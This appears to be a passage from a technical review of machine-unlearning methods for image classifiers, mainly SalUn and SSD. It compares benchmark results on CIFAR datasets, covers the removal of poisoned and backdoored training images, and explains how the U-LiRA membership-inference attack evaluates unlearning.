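In the main test, Fan and colleagues removed random samples from CIFAR-10 and compared SalUn with seven earlier methods on ResNet-18, over ten trials. They also varied the size of the forget set, because they noticed that methods that did well at 10% often did badly at 50%. In the table, the best rival is the earlier method with the smallest average gap, and the retrained model's figures appear in brackets after SalUn's.

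| Forgotten | UA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Non-member rate | Average gap | Best rival's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.85% (5.24%) | 99.62% (100%) | 93.93% (94.26%) | 14.39% (12.88%) | 1.15 | 2.26, ℓ1-sparse |
| 20% | 3.73% (5.31%) | 98.61% (100%) | 92.75% (94.10%) | 13.18% (13.30%) | 1.11 | 2.46, ℓ1-sparse |
| 30% | 6.22% (6.64%) | 95.91% (100%) | 90.72% (92.78%) | 14.11% (14.60%) | 1.76 | 2.63, ℓ1-sparse |
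| 40% | 6.86% (7.01%) | 95.01% (100%) | 89.76% (92.52%) | 15.15% (18.37%) | 2.78 | 2.62, Boundary Expanding |
| 50% | 7.75% (7.91%) | 94.28% (100%) | 89.29% (91.72%) | 16.99% (19.29%) | 2.65 | 3.72, Boundary Expanding |

SalUn has the smallest gap at every size except 40%, where Boundary Expanding is slightly ahead. If the average leaves out the attack, SalUn leads the earlier methods only at 10%, and random labelling does better at every larger size. Boundary Expanding's result at 40% looks partly accidental. It misclassified only 0.86% of the forgotten images, against 7.01% for the retrained model, but its non-member rate happened to be close to the retrained model's at that size, having risen from 3.35% at 30% to 24.87% at 50%.

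SalUn's UA comes closer to the retrained model's as the forget set grows, but its retain accuracy falls. With half of the data forgotten, SalUn's UA is 7.75%, against 7.91% for the retrained model, but it also misclassifies 5.72% of the retained images, while the retrained model gets all of them right. Since SalUn errs almost as often on the images it was supposed to keep, much of its error on the forget set is probably general damage. With 10% of the data forgotten, its error rates were 2.85% on the forget set and 0.38% on the retained images, which is better evidence of targeted forgetting.

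SalUn lowered retain accuracy more on a transformer, Swin-T, to 86.27% with 10% of the data forgotten and 76.25% with 50%. At 10%, its average gap was still smaller than those of the six earlier methods with results for this network (influence unlearning has none), because its non-member rate was within 0.02 points of the retrained model's.

Another version of the paper reports smaller gaps for SalUn in the same ResNet-18 experiment, 0.78 at 10% and 1.97 at 50%.

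In class forgetting on CIFAR-10, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse tie with an average gap of 0.56 points, though Fan and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ1-sparse is slightly better on UA. The tie suggests that the task is too easy to distinguish the better methods, since the target for both UA and the non-member rate is 100%, which a method can reach by suppressing one label.

SalUn's run time barely depends on how much data is forgotten, because it always trains on the whole training set. It took 2.66 minutes to forget 10% of the data and 2.68 minutes to forget 50%. Retraining took 43.29 and 23.90 minutes, so SalUn was about 16 times faster at 10% and 9 times faster at 50%. Most of the speedup comes from running 10 epochs instead of 182. Freezing half of the weights hardly affects the time, since ordinary random labelling, which freezes none, took 2.64 minutes.

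### Several requests in a row

Unlike SSD, SalUn trains on the retained images every time, which should help it cope with a series of requests. Fan and colleagues tested this by removing half of CIFAR-10's training set in five successive steps of 10%. SalUn's average gap stayed between 1.44 and 1.75 points, while fine-tuning's ranged from 2.88 to 6.70.

The final network did better on most scores than the one that forgot half of the data at once:

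| 50% of CIFAR-10 forgotten | UA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Non-member rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7.91% | 100.00% | 91.72% | 19.29% | 0 |
| SalUn, all at once | 7.75% | 94.28% | 89.29% | 16.99% | 2.65 |
| SalUn, in five steps | 4.42% | 100.00% | 92.86% | 21.64% | 1.75 |

Splitting the request avoids the heavy loss of retain accuracy, probably because each round mixes a smaller share of wrong labels into the training data. Splitting also trains the network more in total, but forgetting is weaker as measured by UA, which ends 3.49 points below the retrained model's.

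### Results on CIFAR-100

SalUn also has the smallest average gap on CIFAR-100 at all five forget-set sizes, but the gaps are much larger than on CIFAR-10. The retrained model's scores are again in brackets.

| Forgotten | UA | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Non-member rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.53% (26.47%) | 97.00% (99.97%) | 67.79% (74.13%) | 70.79% (51.00%) | 7.54 |
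| 20% | 25.83% (26.84%) | 96.01% (99.99%) | 65.87% (73.88%) | 64.69% (52.41%) | 6.32 |
| 30% | 27.34% (28.52%) | 94.50% (99.98%) | 63.10% (70.91%) | 62.99% (52.24%) | 6.31 |
| 40% | 25.54% (30.07%) | 94.64% (99.99%) | 62.52% (69.87%) | 60.08% (58.06%) | 4.81 |
| 50% | 26.17% (32.69%) | 94.04% (99.99%) | 61.39% (67.22%) | 59.47% (61.15%) | 5.00 |

At 10%, SalUn was well ahead of the earlier methods: ℓ1-sparse had a gap of 12.68 points and random labelling had one of 20.20. SalUn was still far from matching retraining. Its model misclassified about as many forgotten images as the retrained model did, but the attack labelled 71% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with 51% for the retrained model. SalUn must therefore have left the network too unsure about many of these images, including some it still classified correctly. It also lost more than six points of test accuracy.

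SalUn's average gap falls as the forget set grows, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the non-member rate. The retrained model's rate rises as it has less data to learn from, while SalUn's falls, and the two cross between 40% and 50%. Meanwhile, SalUn's gap in UA grows from 1.06 to 6.52 points and its gap in retain accuracy doubles.

### Evidence that the mask helps

SalUn differs from random labelling mainly in its mask, so comparing the two gives the paper's most direct evidence of the mask's effect. Adding the mask reduced random labelling's average gap from 7.15 points to 1.15 when 10% of CIFAR-10 was forgotten. The random-labelling baseline almost certainly trained on the retain set, as SalUn does, although Fan and colleagues describe it as training on the forget set alone, which would make the comparison unfair. It took about as long as SalUn and ten times as long as Boundary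 Expanding, which also runs for ten epochs but uses only the forget set.

They also added the mask to fine-tuning, gradient ascent and influence unlearning, and report that it brought all three closer to retraining. For gradient ascent, the gap narrowed only slightly, from 4.12 points to 4.06. With influence unlearning, the mask also made UA less sensitive to the regularisation setting.

The difference between 6.00 points for random labelling and 0.06 for gradient ascent makes sense if the mask limits forgetting. Random labelling forgot too much, and freezing half of the weights brought its non-member rate down almost to the retrained model's. Gradient ascent forgot too little, with only 0.69% of the images it was meant to forget misclassified and a non-member rate of 1.70%, and freezing weights cannot make a method forget more.

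The results for 50% appear to contain a copying error. In the table that compares methods with and without the mask, all four scores for random labelling are the same as those at 10%: 7.61%, 99.67%, 92.83% and 37.36%. These give an average gap of 4.95 points, but the paper's main table has different scores for the same experiment and a gap of 6.65. The mask reduced the gap to 2.65 points, so if the main table is right, the error understates the mask's benefit.

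On CIFAR-100, the mask protected other images less well. With 10% of images forgotten, random labelling had 99.81% retain accuracy and 70.03% test accuracy, while SalUn had 97.00% and 67.79%. SalUn had a much smaller average gap only because random labelling misclassified 55.03% of the forgotten images and had a non-member rate of 98.97%.

Tuning may also explain some of SalUn's advantage. Fan and colleagues searched over both the learning rate and the share of trainable weights for SalUn, but only over the learning rate for random labelling. The lowest rate they tried for random labelling was 0.001, twice SalUn's lowest of 0.0005. At a lower rate, random labelling might have over-forgotten less even without a mask. Separating the effect of the mask from that of tuning would require comparing masked and unmasked training at the same settings.

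### How many weights to train

Fan and colleagues also varied the share of trainable weights and compared UA and the non-member rate with the retrained model's. With too few trainable weights, SalUn forgot too little because the network could not move far from its original predictions. With too many, it behaved more like ordinary random labelling and over-forgot, which is consistent with the idea that the mask limits forgetting.

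The best share of weights to train changed with the size of the forget set, so half is a reasonable starting point but does not suit every request. Researchers running a benchmark can find a good share by trying several and comparing the results with a retrained model, but a developer who uses SalUn to avoid retraining has no such model and would have to choose the share another way.

### Which weights to train

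The sparsity study shows that the number of trainable weights matters, but it doesn't show that SalUn has to choose the weights with the largest forget gradients. A comparison with randomly chosen weights would test this. The paper makes that comparison only for image generation, where random masks led to noisier, lower-quality pictures.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* that SalUn selects the wrong weights because its mask ignores whether a weight also matters for the retained images. They propose computing the gradient on the retain set, freezing the weights with the largest gradients and training the rest on the same kind of loss. They compared the two masks on ResNet-18 over five random seeds. The table gives average gaps, with the original SalUn results for reference.

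| Task | SalUn, Fan and colleagues | SalUn, Ding and colleagues | Retain-set mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| One class, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Random sample, CIFAR-100 | 7.54 | 7.91 | 6.80 |
| One class, CIFAR-100 | not given | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The two sets of SalUn results agree well, which independently supports the original figures. The retain-set mask has a smaller gap than SalUn in every task, but the improvement is modest. On random CIFAR-100 samples, its non-member rate is still 19.34 points from the retrained model's, compared with 21.74 for SalUn.

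The theory behind the retain-set mask comes from linear regression with more weights than training examples. Ding and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on the retain set in this setting leaves the loss on the forget set at zero, because the original solution already fits all the data and fine-tuning doesn't change it. If the developer first deletes the part of the solution that serves only the forgotten data, fine-tuning gives the same losses as retraining. Deleting parts that both sets share leaves errors on the retain set, unless the fine-tuning data are rich enough to restore those parts.

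This theorem supports protecting shared weights, but it applies only loosely to SalUn. It concerns setting weights to zero before fine-tuning, whereas SalUn starts from the original values and trains the selected weights on both sets. A shared weight can keep its value if changing it would reduce accuracy on the retained images. That may be why a mask computed without the retain set does only slightly worse.

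The mask probably matters most when there is no retain set to train on. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) added SalUn's mask to the unlearning method AMUN. The mask improved results when AMUN had no access to the retain set, but made little difference when it did. The paper's explanation is that both the mask and the retained images stop training from changing weights unrelated to the forget set, so a method that has one gains little from the other. SalUn always trains on the retain set. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) replaced its mask with a random one of the same size, and the network still held as much information about the forgotten CIFAR-10 class as it did with the original mask.

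## Comparisons that run many methods together

Neither Foster and colleagues (SSD) nor Fan and colleagues (SalUn) tested the two methods against each other. The two groups also used different forget sets and attacks, so readers cannot tell from their papers which method is better.

Later comparisons fill only part of this gap. The benchmark of 18 methods by Cadet and colleagues includes SalUn but not SSD. Li and colleagues compared 23 methods, including both SSD and SalUn. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also tests both, but compares fewer methods. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tests SSD but not SalUn, and mainly studies whether an unlearned network still recognises slightly altered copies of the forgotten images.

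Researchers who want to compare methods often have to reimplement them first. Li and colleagues checked 49 papers from 2019 to 2024 on unlearning in image classifiers. Only 28 came with code, and only 12 of those had full instructions for installing, running and configuring it.

### Deep Unlearn's three rankings

Cadet and colleagues studied forgetting a random 10% of the training images. For each CIFAR dataset, they set aside 7,500 of the 50,000 training images for choosing settings, trained on the other 42,500, and made 4,250 of those the forget set. They used the same forget set throughout and repeated every test on ten original models with different starting weights. They allowed 300 combinations of settings for tuning each method.

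The comparison used ResNet-18 and TinyViT, a small vision transformer with about as many weights. Both networks ran on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes). ResNet-18 also ran on UTKFace (face photographs), for nine tests in all.

In each test, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into a best, an average and a worst group. One ranking counts how often a method reached the best group on retention deviation, which measures how far its accuracies are from the retrained model's. Another does the same for indiscernibility, which is high when an attack cannot separate forgotten images from unseen ones. The last ranking counts how often a method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method matched or beat it on both scores. These are the counts out of nine for the better-known methods:

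| Method | Best group, retention deviation | Best group, indiscernibility | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Convolution Transpose | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Successive random labels | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
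| Fisher forgetting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masked Small Gradients ties with fine-tuning on retention deviation and with Convolution Transpose on indiscernibility. A different method, Confuse-Finetune-Weaken, comes first in the frontier ranking. This method, which took third place in the NeurIPS competition, adds noise to the convolutional layers, trains on the retain set, and adds noise again near the end.

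Masked Small Gradients was never on the frontier because some other method always did slightly better. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, for example, it had a retention deviation of 0.08 and an indiscernibility of 0.99, while SCRUB had 0.07 and 0.99. Cadet and colleagues still recommend Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, which also resisted the stronger U-LiRA attack. Their recommendation is reasonable for someone who wants a method that rarely fails, but the frontier count doesn't support calling Masked Small Gradients the best.

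Being on the frontier also doesn't always mean that a method forgets well. CF-k, which fine-tunes only the last layers, was on it only once, on CIFAR-10 with TinyViT, because it had the lowest retention deviation, 0.06. Its indiscernibility was 0.96, barely above the original model's 0.95, so by that measure it had hardly forgotten anything.

SalUn's published rank is fourth on retention deviation and third on indiscernibility, but six methods are ahead of it on retention deviation and five on indiscernibility. This is because tied methods share a rank and no rank is skipped after a tie.

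The groups also depend on how close the scores are in each test. Convolution Transpose was in the worst group on CIFAR-10 with a retention deviation of 0.14, while SalUn was in the best group on CIFAR-100 with 0.18. Four of the nine tests use MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, where there is little to forget. The original ResNet-18 on MNIST already had a retention deviation of 0.01 and an indiscernibility of 0.98. With ResNet-18, SalUn missed the best group for retention deviation only on these two datasets, so its middling rank doesn't indicate that it performs poorly on CIFAR.

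Fisher forgetting failed to produce ten usable models in any of the nine tests. It is the method in the benchmark most closely related to SSD, but the two change the weights so differently that its failure is weak evidence about how well SSD works.

### The CIFAR scores behind the rankings

The individual scores are more informative than the counts. Each cell below gives retention deviation, where 0 is best, followed by indiscernibility, where 1 is best. Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, which won the NeurIPS competition, first trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for forgotten images. It then alternates between pushing the network's outputs for forgotten images away from those for retained images and training normally on the retain set.

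| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, TinyViT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, TinyViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16, 0.89 | 0.15, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.74 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 0.07, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.92 | 0.13, 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.09, 1.00 | 0.07, 0.98 | 0.05, 0.99 | 0.15, 1.00 |
| Successive random labels | 0.10, 0.98 | 0.08, 0.99 | 0.06, 0.98 | 0.11, 0.97 |
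| Convolution Transpose | 0.14, 0.99 | 0.17, 1.00 | 0.07, 0.99 | 0.17, 0.99 |
| SCRUB | 0.07, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.99 | 0.15, 0.98 | 0.35, 0.93 |
| SalUn | 0.08, 0.96 | 0.08, 0.99 | 0.18, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.98 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 0.08, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.99 | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.15, 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, plain fine-tuning (a retention deviation of 0.05) and random labelling (0.06) both beat SalUn (0.18). SalUn's network was 49% accurate on the forget set and 51% on the test set, compared with 55% on both for the retrained model. Masked Small Gradients did worse than every usable method except gradient ascent, with a test accuracy of 38%. The order of the first three methods doesn't carry over to TinyViT on the same images, where SalUn has a deviation of 0.10, random labelling 0.11 and fine-tuning 0.15.

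Fine-tuning's success is surprising, because in other papers it barely forgets. Here it lowered accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 images from 98% to 55%, the same as the retrained model. SalUn scored worse on this test but was at least twice as fast, taking 9% of the retraining time, compared with about 19% for fine-tuning and 27% for random labelling. The methods' settings were chosen only for accuracy and resistance to the attack, so slow settings were not penalised.

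These results also bear on whether SalUn needs its mask. Successive random labels is similar to SalUn without the mask, except that it draws new labels at every epoch. After equal tuning, it did better than SalUn on one of the four CIFAR tests, equally well on another, and slightly worse on two. Fan and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for the mask. The difference supports the suspicion that part of the advantage they found came from tuning SalUn more thoroughly than random labelling.

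Some of the networks in this benchmark have low accuracy. The retrained ResNet-18 reached only 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74% in Fan and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model was more accurate than the original on both the retain set (100% against 96%) and the test set (87% against 85%), despite training on less data. The retention deviations on CIFAR-10 therefore partly measure how well the two networks were trained rather than the effect of forgetting.

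### SSD and SalUn on random samples

Bai and colleagues tested both methods on random samples of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each of their five random seeds changed both the forget set and the starting weights. Their attack score is a non-member rate, as in the SalUn paper. SFRON, a later method, also scales its updates by each weight's importance. In the "filtered SalUn" rows, Bai and colleagues apply their own method, spectral saliency unlearning (SSU), to SalUn.

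| Forgotten | Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Non-member rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 94.57% | 100.00% | 94.25% | 13.35% | 0 |
| 10% | Filtered SalUn | 97.06% | 99.38% | 93.26% | 13.38% | 1.10 |
| 10% | SalUn | 97.03% | 99.28% | 93.16% | 13.78% | 1.21 |
| 10% | SFRON | 97.26% | 99.79% | 94.13% | 8.24% | 2.04 |
| 10% | SSD | 99.48% | 99.46% | 93.31% | 2.47% | 4.31 |
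| 10% | Fine-tuning | 99.91% | 99.95% | 94.11% | 1.29% | 4.42 |
| 50% | Retrained | 91.07% | 100.00% | 90.70% | 20.77% | 0 |
| 50% | Filtered SalUn | 93.07% | 94.86% | 89.43% | 16.86% | 3.21 |
| 50% | SalUn | 96.04% | 97.37% | 91.34% | 14.09% | 3.91 |
| 50% | SFRON | 95.87% | 99.95% | 93.04% | 11.68% | 4.07 |
| 50% | Fine-tuning | 99.91% | 99.97% | 94.02% | 1.54% | 7.85 |
| 50% | SSD | 99.99% | 99.99% | 94.48% | 0.66% | 8.20 |

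At 10% forgetting, SalUn's average gap of 1.21 points is close to the 1.15 that Fan and colleagues reported and the 1.39 that Ding and colleagues reported. At 50%, the gap is 3.91 points, noticeably worse than the 2.65 in the SalUn paper, because SalUn forgot too little in this comparison.

SSD barely changed the network. With a 10% forget set, its average gap was 4.31 points, close to the gaps of about 4.7 for several methods that left the network with 100% accuracy on the forget set. The small change it made affected forgotten and retained images about equally, with 0.52% of the forgotten images and 0.54% of the retained ones misclassified. With a 50% forget set, the network misclassified about one forgotten image in 10,000.

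Bai and colleagues do not report their values of α and λ, so a better threshold might have helped SSD. They also seem to have tuned their baselines unevenly. SCRUB left 100% of the forgotten images correctly classified in both tests, although Cadet and colleagues found settings that made it one of the best methods on CIFAR-10. The table is good evidence that SSD can fail on random samples, but weaker evidence that it would fail with any settings.

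SalUn's lead over SFRON at 50% is small and depends on the scoring. SFRON's forgetting was much better targeted, as it misclassified 4.13% of the forgotten images and only 0.05% of the retained ones, while SalUn misclassified 3.96% and 2.63%. SFRON has a larger average gap partly because its test accuracy is 2.34 points above the retrained model's, which the average counts as an error. Without test accuracy, SFRON's average gap would be 4.65 points and SalUn's 4.76.

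At each training step, SSU splits each layer's gradient matrix into components and discards the weakest 30%. The argument is that a component can be weak because the gradients for forgetting and retention nearly cancel, so a small step along it would improve one loss and worsen the other. The improvement over SalUn at 10% was only 0.11 points, though it appeared with all five seeds. The improvement also depends on the cut-off, since discarding 50% of the components gave a gap of 1.23, no better than SalUn alone.

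Bai and colleagues offer the same argument as a theoretical justification for masks like SalUn's, but the theorem supports a different mask from the one SalUn uses. If the forget gradient for a weight is 0.50 and the retain gradient is −0.48, the combined gradient is 0.02, and a mask that drops small combined gradients would freeze the weight. SalUn builds its mask from the forget gradient alone, so it would probably train this weight, although by the argument the weight should be frozen.

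### Results that change with the forget set

Li and colleagues compared the methods on several kinds of forget set, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They took the settings from the original papers, which for SSD would mean α = 10 and λ = 1, and they don't report how much the results vary across random seeds. The table shows results for the three main tasks, including the non-member rate from the confidence-based attack.

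| Forget set | Model | Test accuracy | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Non-member rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 airplanes | Retrained | 84.15% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| All 5,000 airplanes | SSD | 83.81% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| All 5,000 airplanes | SalUn | 84.33% | 100.00% | 3.48% | 100.00% |
| 1,000 airplanes | Retrained | 93.03% | 100.00% | 93.40% | 13.70% |
| 1,000 airplanes | SSD | 82.37% | 91.33% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
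| 1,000 airplanes | SalUn | 93.13% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.30% |
| 1,000 random images | Retrained | 92.93% | 100.00% | 90.10% | 19.00% |
| 1,000 random images | SSD | 50.14% | 52.72% | 52.00% | 44.90% |
| 1,000 random images | SalUn | 92.64% | 100.00% | 98.60% | 15.00% |

SSD matched retraining almost perfectly when the forget set contained every airplane. When it contained only a fifth of them, SSD still seems to have erased the whole class. Its error on the retain set was 8.7%, and the other 4,000 airplanes make up 8.2% of that set. Its test accuracy fell by nearly 11 points, about what a network would lose by getting every airplane wrong.

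Hsu and colleagues found the same thing when they removed half of the airplanes, in three trials with the same network design. SSD's model misclassified 66.45% of the forgotten airplanes, compared with 9.47% for the retrained model. SSD's model also misclassified 3.51% of the retain set. If all of those errors were airplanes, it misclassified about 67% of the airplanes it was supposed to keep, which is about the same share as for the forgotten ones.

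SSD's average gap in this test was 20.65 points, compared with 8.34 for the original model, so leaving the network unchanged would have given a better result. Among earlier methods, NegGrad+ had the smallest gap at 2.71, slightly larger than the 2.65 of RURK, the method Hsu and colleagues propose. RURK resembles NegGrad+ but also raises the loss on slightly altered copies of the forgotten images.

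SalUn fails differently when it has to forget only part of a class. In the test with 1,000 airplanes, its network still correctly classified every image it was meant to forget, but the attack labelled 99.30% of them as unseen, against 13.70% for the retrained model. The network had become far less confident about these images. The attack result shows that SalUn over-forgot them, although accuracy alone would suggest that it forgot too little.

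Li and colleagues also chose forget sets by difficulty, using the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss as the easy set and the 1,000 with the highest loss as the hard set. On the hard set, SalUn was the only method that came within ten points of the retrained model's forget accuracy (75.90% against 67.30%) while keeping test accuracy above 90%. On the easy set, the retrained model still classified 93.10% of the images correctly, and SalUn classified all of them correctly. Leaving the original network unchanged would give an average gap of 4.9 points on the easy set with the confidence attack. SalUn's average gap was 12.0 points, again because the network lost too much confidence.

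SSD is much faster than SalUn in this comparison, taking 0.8% of the retraining time to remove 1,000 images, compared with 8% for SalUn. But Bai and colleagues report similar times for removing 10% of CIFAR-10, with 2.78 minutes for SSD and 2.61 for SalUn. Computing the importances can cancel out the time SSD saves, unless the developer has stored them in advance.

The methods that Cadet and colleagues recommend did badly in this benchmark. On 1,000 random images, test accuracy fell to 65.55% with Convolution Transpose and 84.20% with Masked Small Gradients. Without new settings for CIFAR, these two competition entries did the network more harm than good. The two benchmarks' results probably differ more because of tuning than because of the methods.

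### Why SSD works on classes but not on random samples

SSD can find weights that are specifically important for a whole class, but the weights important for a large random sample are much the same as those for the full dataset.

The size of the forget set also matters. With the default threshold of 10, SSD selects no weights once the forget set reaches 10% of the data, so it would leave the model unchanged in both tests by Bai and colleagues. This fits their results, especially at 50%.

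The same limit should also stop SSD from forgetting a CIFAR-10 class, which is 10% of the data, yet Li and colleagues got an excellent result on one. The likely reason is the batch averaging in the published code. Suppose that a weight's gradients on airplanes have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, that the mean square on the other classes is 1, and that the mean over the whole training set is 0. Then the two ways of calculating importance, with batches of 64, give:

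| Forget set | Ratio by the formula | Ratio with batch averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All airplanes | 5 / 1.4 = 3.6 | (1 + 4/64) / (1.4/64) = 49 |
| A random 10% | 1.4 / 1.4 = 1 | (1.4/64) / (1.4/64) = 1 |

Averaging cancels the gradients in a mixed batch but keeps the direction they share in a batch of airplanes. The ratio for the class therefore rises far above the threshold, while the ratio for the random sample stays at 1. If this is what happened, SSD succeeds on CIFAR-10 classes because it departs from its own formula, and a corrected version would need a lower threshold.

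None of this explains why forgetting 1,000 random images reduced test accuracy to 50%. When the forget set is small, a few unusual images with very large gradients may dominate the average and push many weights over the threshold. Foster and colleagues also saw the damage vary a lot between sets of 100 random images. But the 1,000 images with the highest loss, which should have large gradients, did less harm, leaving test accuracy at 65.40%. That difference could be due to chance, since there is only one result for each forget set.

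### Removing poisoned and mislabelled images

Corrective unlearning removes harmful images, such as those an attacker planted or a labeller mislabelled, rather than images someone has asked to delete. It matters less here whether an image can be identified as training data, and low accuracy on the forget set can be the right goal because the labels to be forgotten are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10 and assumed that the developer had already found every poisoned image. In the label-flipping attack, they swapped the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 training images between fixed pairs of classes. In the backdoor attack, they added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to the corner of 5,000 images and labelled them all as airplanes. A network trained on these images classifies images without the patch normally but predicts "airplane" for images with it.

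SSD removed the backdoor and kept the network's accuracy on clean images, as did SalUn and most of the other methods. In the label-flipping attack with 2,500 images, SSD also stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels, but it clearly lowered test accuracy. SalUn, SCRUB and Forget-Contrast-Strengthen were among the methods that stopped the network from reproducing the wrong labels and preserved test accuracy, with either 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels. With 5,000, ℓ1-sparse gave the best balance between the two.

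This pattern agrees with SSD's results on clean data. The backdoor images all share a patch and a label, so they probably depend on some of the same weights, much as images of a single class do. The images with flipped labels are spread over all ten classes and share no feature that SSD could detect.

Some methods that cope with wrong labels cannot remove a backdoor. Forget-Contrast-Strengthen kept its clean accuracy, but the model still classified about 35% of images with the backdoor patch as airplanes. After retraining, the figure was roughly 10%, which is the share of test images that are airplanes. The attack also kept a high success rate after Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose.

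Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) found less success with backdoors. In their experiments, as summarised by Hsu and colleagues, backdoor behaviour persisted after unlearning with leading methods but did not appear in a cleanly retrained network. Assuming that the developer knows every poisoned image also makes the task easier than it may be in practice. If some poisoned images remain undetected in the retain set, even a retrained network will learn the trigger again.

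### Leading methods by task and score

SSD leads at forgetting a whole class, and SalUn or a variant of it does well at forgetting random samples. Changing the network or the attack often changes which method leads. Results in the table are for ResNet-18 unless it names another network. The average gaps for Li and colleagues are calculated from their published scores and exclude the three methods that they ran on differently trained networks.

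| Task | Score | Leader | SalUn | SSD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, confidence attack | SSD, 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.09 | Li and colleagues |
| Whole class, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, entropy attack | SCRUB, 1.39 | 10.32 | 9.31 | Li and colleagues |
| A fifth of one class, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, confidence attack | PGU (projected-gradient unlearning), 1.91 | 23.08 | 49.76 | Li and colleagues |
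| Half of one class, CIFAR-10 | Average gap | RURK, 2.65 | Not tested | 20.65 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1,000 random images, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, confidence attack | SalUn, 3.20 | 3.20 | 38.52 | Li and colleagues |
| 1,000 random images, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, entropy attack | Bad Teacher, 2.48 | 3.65 | 33.02 | Li and colleagues |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-10 | Average gap | Filtered SalUn, 1.10 | 1.21 | 4.31 | Bai and colleagues |
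| Random 50%, CIFAR-10 | Average gap | Filtered SalUn, 3.21 | 3.91 | 8.20 | Bai and colleagues |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-10 | Retention deviation | Four methods, including SCRUB and NegGrad+, 0.07 | 0.08 | Not tested | Cadet and colleagues |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-100 | Retention deviation | Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, 0.04 | 0.18 | Not tested | Cadet and colleagues |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-100, TinyViT | Retention deviation | SalUn and Confuse-Finetune-Weaken, 0.10 | 0.10 | Not tested | Cadet and colleagues |
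| 5,000 flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy and removal of wrong labels | ℓ1-sparse | Effective | Not among the effective methods | Li and colleagues |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy and attack success | No single leader | Effective | Effective | Li and colleagues |

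## Stronger membership attacks

Most of the attack scores above come from attacks that apply one decision rule to every image. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that such scores make unlearning look more private than it is. They compared single-rule attacks with U-LiRA, a version of the likelihood ratio attack for unlearning that builds a separate rule for each image. On CIFAR-10, the single-rule attack did little better than guessing against the best unlearning methods, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

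### Why a single rule misses leakage

A network is usually confident that a typical photograph of a dog shows a dog, whether or not it trained on that photograph. But for an unusual picture, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa, it might give "dog" a probability of 92% if it trained on the picture and 60% if it did not.

Suppose an attacker labels an image as training data whenever the network's confidence is above 95%. This rule labels the typical dog as training data even if the network wasn't trained on it, and misses the unusual dog when the network was trained on it. An attacker who knew the normal range of confidence for each image would learn a good deal from the unusual dog, but nothing from the typical one.

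Cadet and colleagues showed this weakness in practice when they ran their basic attack on ten ResNet-18 networks that they had retrained on CIFAR-100 without the forget set. The attack assigned 10% of the removed images to the forget set in all ten networks, although none of the networks had trained on them. An attack that guessed by coin flip for each network would do this for about 0.1% of the images (one in 1,024). The attack was probably responding to each image's difficulty, which stays much the same from one network to the next.

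The same study found some images that 13 of the 18 methods failed to hide from the attack with any of the ten seeds, and described these images as difficult to forget. Some of them may be false alarms of the same kind. To check, an attacker has to compare each image's score with its scores in networks that never trained on it.

### How U-LiRA works

U-LiRA adapts an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, LiRA, which tests whether a network trained on a given image. After unlearning, the attacker has to distinguish a network that trained on the image and then unlearned it from one that never saw it. The attacker creates examples of both, known as shadow models. For an image x with label y, the procedure is:

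1. Draw many training sets that contain x and train a network on each.
2. Apply the unlearning method to each network, with x in the forget set, and record the probability p that the unlearned network gives to y.
3. Train other networks on the same sets without x and record their p as well.
4. Rescale each probability to φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ), which spreads out values close to 0 or 1.
5. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from the unlearned networks, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and another to the scores from the networks that never saw x, with μ_n and σ_n.
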